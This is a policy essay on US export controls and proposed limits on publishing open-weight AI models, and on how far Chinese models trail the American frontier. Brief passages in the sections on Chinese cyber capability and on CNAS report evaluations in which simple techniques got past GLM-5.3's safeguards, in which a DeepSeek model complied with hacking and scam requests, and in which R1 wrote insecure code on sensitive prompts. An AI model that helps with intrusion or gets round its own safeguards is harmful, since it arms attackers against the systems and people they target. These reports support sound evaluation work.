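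The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. The published model could come from any country, so a strong enough Chinese release would have exempted some American closed models.

The weight controls never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised a replacement.

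### Hawley's ban on AI trade with China

Senator Hawley's bill, S. 321, is much blunter. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presented it as a way to stop American money and data from strengthening a rival, days after DeepSeek had unsettled American technology stocks.

The import and export bans in the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would take effect 180 days after enactment. The bill's definition of AI includes any software or process that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or "collect data". The export ban would cover any technology that could contribute to AI capabilities.

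People who wilfully broke the import or export ban would face the criminal penalties in the 2018 Act, which include up to 20 years in prison. A separate offence, covering AI research in China or with Chinese companies and universities, would carry fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals, along with the loss of federal contracts and grants. The bill would also restrict investment in Chinese AI companies linked to the military, surveillance or human-rights abuses.

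Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that if an American researcher posts an AI codebase publicly, the bill would treat a download by a Chinese company, university or government body as an export. The same reasoning applies to weights. The exclusion for published material might not help, because it is a regulation and Congress can override it by statute. But the bill borrows its definition of "export" from the 2018 Act and leaves the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules, so the department might try to keep such an exclusion.

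Gupta and Reddie's main criticism is that the bill would damage American research more than Chinese AI. Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch, the most widely used software library for building neural networks, and American developers could not easily separate that code from the rest. About 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese AI papers have an American one. They also doubt that the government has enough staff to enforce such a broad law. Their claim that the definition covers practically all software is persuasive given the bill's wording, though implementing rules might narrow the definition.

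The Just Security article on open-source export controls objects to the controls themselves because developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access, and people in China could still get the file through theft or a middleman. It instead proposes judging each model by its risks and releasing the most dangerous ones only to vetted researchers. That would still restrict publication, but it would also address misuse by Americans, which an export ban would not. S. 321 has not moved beyond its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

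### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The government used export controls against a deployed American model for the first time on 12 June 2026. BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that BIS cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had reversed the decision by 1 July.

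Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed, but they think the directive taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised that no border could cut users off from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories, so a ban on foreign access can keep a company's own engineers from its best models.

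The episode shows how quickly BIS can act against a single company, but not that it can stop publication. Anthropic had kept the weights private, so the exclusion for published material was not at issue. The dispute was over whether using a model on someone else's servers counts as an export. Only 17 months earlier, the diffusion rule had imposed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

If BIS sent a similar order to a developer about to publish its weights, it could argue that the weights are still unpublished technology and that posting them would be an export. The developer could reply that posting a file on a public website is publishing under section 734.7. An order issued after publication could do little about copies already in China.

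Informal pressure might work better than an order. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as government approval in practice. Officials could ask the same of a company planning an open release, but a company that refused could test the limits of their legal power.

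### Federal testing and the pending bills

The federal testing framework that the administration completed in August 2026 does not fill this gap, because it reportedly exempts open weights. The framework is voluntary and concerns models' hacking abilities before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration likely exempted open weights because reviewing safeguards is less useful when users can remove them, and because it wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

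The trade publication Forkast reports that the framework also rules out reading any of its terms as a restriction on open models after their release, but that officials have indicated this exclusion could change. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published in August by Senator Schiff's office, senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to justify limits on its release, export or use by foreigners.

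Of the Senate bills, S. 2938 most clearly covers open weights. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system. A developer that deployed without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Reason (2025) describes the programme as requiring the department's approval, whereas LegisLetter describes a duty to participate and hand over materials, including weights. If the duty is only to participate, a developer could still publish a model that had tested badly.

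Other proposals would let the government block a release, but how they would treat open weights is less clear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In early December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

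A bill with a general requirement for approval before release would cover publishing weights unless it made an exception. It would also avoid export law's exclusion for published information, because it would regulate release inside the United States and would not depend on an export. A developer could still object on free-speech grounds, and the government would have to defend a licence requirement that applied to publication for Americans as well as foreigners.

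## The debate after DeepSeek and the rise of Chinese open models

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model and its weights on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. In the March 2025 CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen wrote that R1 was roughly as good as the best American models of mid-2024. American developers had never published the weights of those models, so DeepSeek had come close to them without the access to weights that supporters of limits want to deny.

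### Two readings of R1

Some analysts took R1 as proof that denying China technology does not work. The United States had restricted chip exports since October 2022, and a Chinese laboratory had nearly caught up anyway. *Deepseek* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the controls had delayed Chinese innovation without stopping it and that Washington would have to rethink its strategy. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, thought the controls had even spurred Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips.

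Others wanted tighter controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* warned that easing export controls would send tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips to China just as Chinese companies were preparing to build much larger systems.

Allen mostly takes the second view. The 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia reduced the data speed and legally sold nearly equivalent chips to China until October 2023. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model beneath R1, on these chips. Allen therefore sees R1 mainly as a result of a badly drafted rule. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

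The widely cited training cost of about $5.6 million understates what R1 took to develop. It covers only the final training run of V3 and leaves out earlier experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

Allen's argument depends on how well China would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. He thinks China might already have been ahead. But he also describes how Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and how smuggling networks completed deals worth over $100 million each. He concludes that even very strict controls are unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two.

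Allen suggests in his paper that the advantage in AI may be moving from secrets such as weights to assets such as data centres, because rivals can copy a secret but still need chips to use it at scale. This supports the denial argument's premise that China is short of chips, but it also makes the weights themselves less promising to guard.

### How far Chinese models trail

Several organizations have since measured the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It then tested a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind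 on cyber*, covered Z.ai's next model.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Skills compared | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 are the intervals between its release in June 2026 and the release of the American models it matched.

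The British institute tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used few networks, and none had active defenders. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

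It also cautioned that these results could not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, did not repeat it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

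A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it thought the model was so capable at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

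The GLM-5.3 weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, whereas Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two findings need not conflict, because Barry uses a general index of cyber ability and Anthropic examined one especially dangerous skill. A policy based on a single figure for "the gap" could easily fail to account for this difference.

### What withholding a model would deny

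Suppose China's best model is six months behind the frontier, and an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that is nine months behind. Withholding them would deny China nothing, because it already has a better model. If the American model were only two months behind, China would match it in four months at its present pace, so withholding the weights would keep a model that good from China for at most four months.

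In general, withholding an American model's weights denies China at most the difference between China's lag and the model's own lag, or no time if the model's lag is larger. This limit holds as long as China's lag does not grow. The actual delay could be shorter because Chinese developers might steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through its hosted service or speed up their own work. If tighter chip controls made China fall further behind, withholding weights would deny it more time, so the two policies are complementary.

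The British estimate is that Chinese models are four to seven months behind the frontier, rather than the hypothetical six. On that estimate, withholding an American model two months behind the frontier would delay China's hacking abilities by two to five months at most. The delay may be even shorter, because the institute tested published models and Chinese laboratories may have better unreleased ones.

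The effect of withholding weights also depends on the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in a ranking that two House committees consulted in 2026. Withholding a model of that standard would deny China little or no general ability, so the case for limits concerns future releases close to the frontier. Supporters can fairly argue that limits would delay China with every generation of models, and that a constant lead of a few months matters when abilities jump as they did in April 2026. Such a lead matters less for weapons and command systems, which armed forces take years to bring into service.

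### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, may shorten the delay further, because it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which Allen considers strong evidence that the company had trained them on OpenAI's outputs. An article in Just Security describes February 2026 disclosures of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in September that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns.

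Keeping weights private makes it harder to copy a model through distillation but does not prevent it. Allen notes that the more advanced forms of distillation need access to a model's internals, which publishing the weights would provide.

The Trump administration has responded by threatening the companies involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July 2026, five days after Kimi K3 appeared (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

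### From American weights to Chinese ones

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China still wanted to limit exports of AI models to China and ban federal purchases of Chinese ones (Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*). By September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

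CNAS, which published Withers's case for limits in 2024, made a similar shift. Its August 2026 article in Just Security opposes a ban on Chinese models because no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The article also describes inaction as dangerous. One DeepSeek model had complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Running the model on American servers keeps data out of China but does not remove that behaviour.

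The article proposes regular public tests of Chinese models and voluntary standards that cloud companies and federal buyers could adopt. It estimates that CAISI would need about $60 million a year for the tests. The results could then justify narrower restrictions. The Commerce Department already has powers over foreign technology in American networks, which it used in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Tighter chip controls and sanctions for distillation would slow China's developers, but none of these measures would keep American weights from China.

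A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published on 20 November 2026, found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to trace. It attributed the models' spread to low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance that no American open model matches at the price. The report also concluded that much of China's progress rests on abilities taken from American models, that Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing.

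Much of the evidence comes from three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a Moonshot model, which became public only when an outside developer noticed. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. In the wider market, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over a year, though a download does not show that anyone used the model.

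The chairmen compare the use of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. The company said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. The Huawei comparison fits products like Cursor better, because their customers may not know which model they depend on.

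The report's first recommendation is an American open-weight programme. It also calls for an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An American model released under the programme would help Chinese laboratories little if it only equalled Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but one near the frontier could save them months.

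### Who still wants limits on American releases

Hawley is the clearest case, since his stalled trade bill, S. 321, would still cover American weights. Moolenaar, who sponsored the ENFORCE Act, now endorses a report recommending more American open models. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, his House Select Committee on China promotes bills including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences for advanced chips, and the SCALE Act, which would tie chip exports to China's own production capacity. Mark Montgomery of FDD, also a critic of Beijing, told Smalley that the House report matters because it shows the danger of America failing to compete seriously in cheap open models.

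In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst McGuire says that nobody in Washington is pushing to ban open weights and that officials object to the models' Chinese origin. This claim overlooks Hawley's bill but otherwise fits the record. Pressure on American publishers now comes more from people worried about misuse. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned in August about open models with near-frontier hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

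### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House was reportedly considering an outright ban on Chinese open-weight models (CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Microsoft also published. Signatories included Meta, Palantir, IBM and CrowdStrike.

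The letter, which does not mention China, first argues on economic grounds that small companies, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without paying frontier prices, and that competition then lowers prices throughout the industry. The signatories accept that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still oppose "premature restrictions". They want lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which developers use on their own models, from unlawful copying. Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia is the most obvious example, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

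Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement published by the company, saying it had never sought a ban on open weights. He agrees with much of the economic case. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States, whether open or closed, and use it for military superiority or repression. He writes that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military and security services.

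Amodei asks for strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment because he thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. He also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them. The mandatory safety tests he wants would have to be global to be effective, since a test that only American developers had to pass would not have stopped the release of GLM-5.3. China would therefore have to take part, which Amodei thinks is possible for biological weapons because Beijing has its own reasons to fear them.

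### Whether openness favours defenders

The two sides disagree most directly about security. The industry letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open release lets many teams find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks the opposite outcome is at least as likely.

Evidence from cybersecurity supports both sides of the debate. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and a hospital or small software company without access to restricted models may gain a great deal from an open one. But the best-documented success for defenders came from restricting access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The House committees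 cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

The letter's claim looks weaker for biology than for software, where companies can send out a fix overnight. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

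Openness probably helps defenders most when they can act on what they find before attackers do, and when they previously lacked a good model. The letter's claim is unproven as a general rule. The balance also changes once a dangerous model is public. An American open model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little to what attackers can already download.

### The argument about losing the market

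Opponents of limits also say that restrictions would give China the world market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this might happen. Chinese laboratories publish capable models cheaply, users abroad adopt and adapt them, and the resulting improvements attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Qwen by March 2026. After Kimi K3's release, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* warned that Congress might stop American companies from catching up. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when R1 came out, cited Kimi K3 to argue that America would create approval requirements that Beijing would ignore.

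The history only partly supports the argument that limiting American releases would help Chinese open models overtake American ones. Chinese open models took the lead while American companies were free to publish theirs. The ENFORCE Act never passed, and the diffusion rule exempted published weights. American companies kept their best models closed by choice, so regulation cannot explain why American open models fell behind. Limits could still widen the gap by discouraging investment in American open models, especially if developers could not tell in advance what they would be allowed to publish.

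A narrow limit such as Withers's would do less commercial damage than a broad one. But the House report lists near-frontier performance among the reasons companies choose Chinese models, so American developers could lose some customers even under a narrow limit. In *AI Confusion*, Granados Hernández thinks it is becoming difficult to both deny China capabilities and build a competitive American industry. Amodei, however, argues that market share matters less than which country has the strongest models, open or not.

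### Possible limits from Beijing

Chinese weights may not remain available on present terms. According to the CNAS article, Moonshot already requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 and have annual revenue above $20 million. The House report says, without giving details, that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

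Under such a limit, Airbnb could keep running the copies of Qwen it already has, but American companies would stop receiving better versions. The limit would also weaken the argument that Chinese models will replace any American ones held back. The gap would be harder to measure, because CAISI and its British counterpart depend on models they can obtain. Officials applying Withers's rule would have to guess the capabilities of a model that Beijing had kept inside China.
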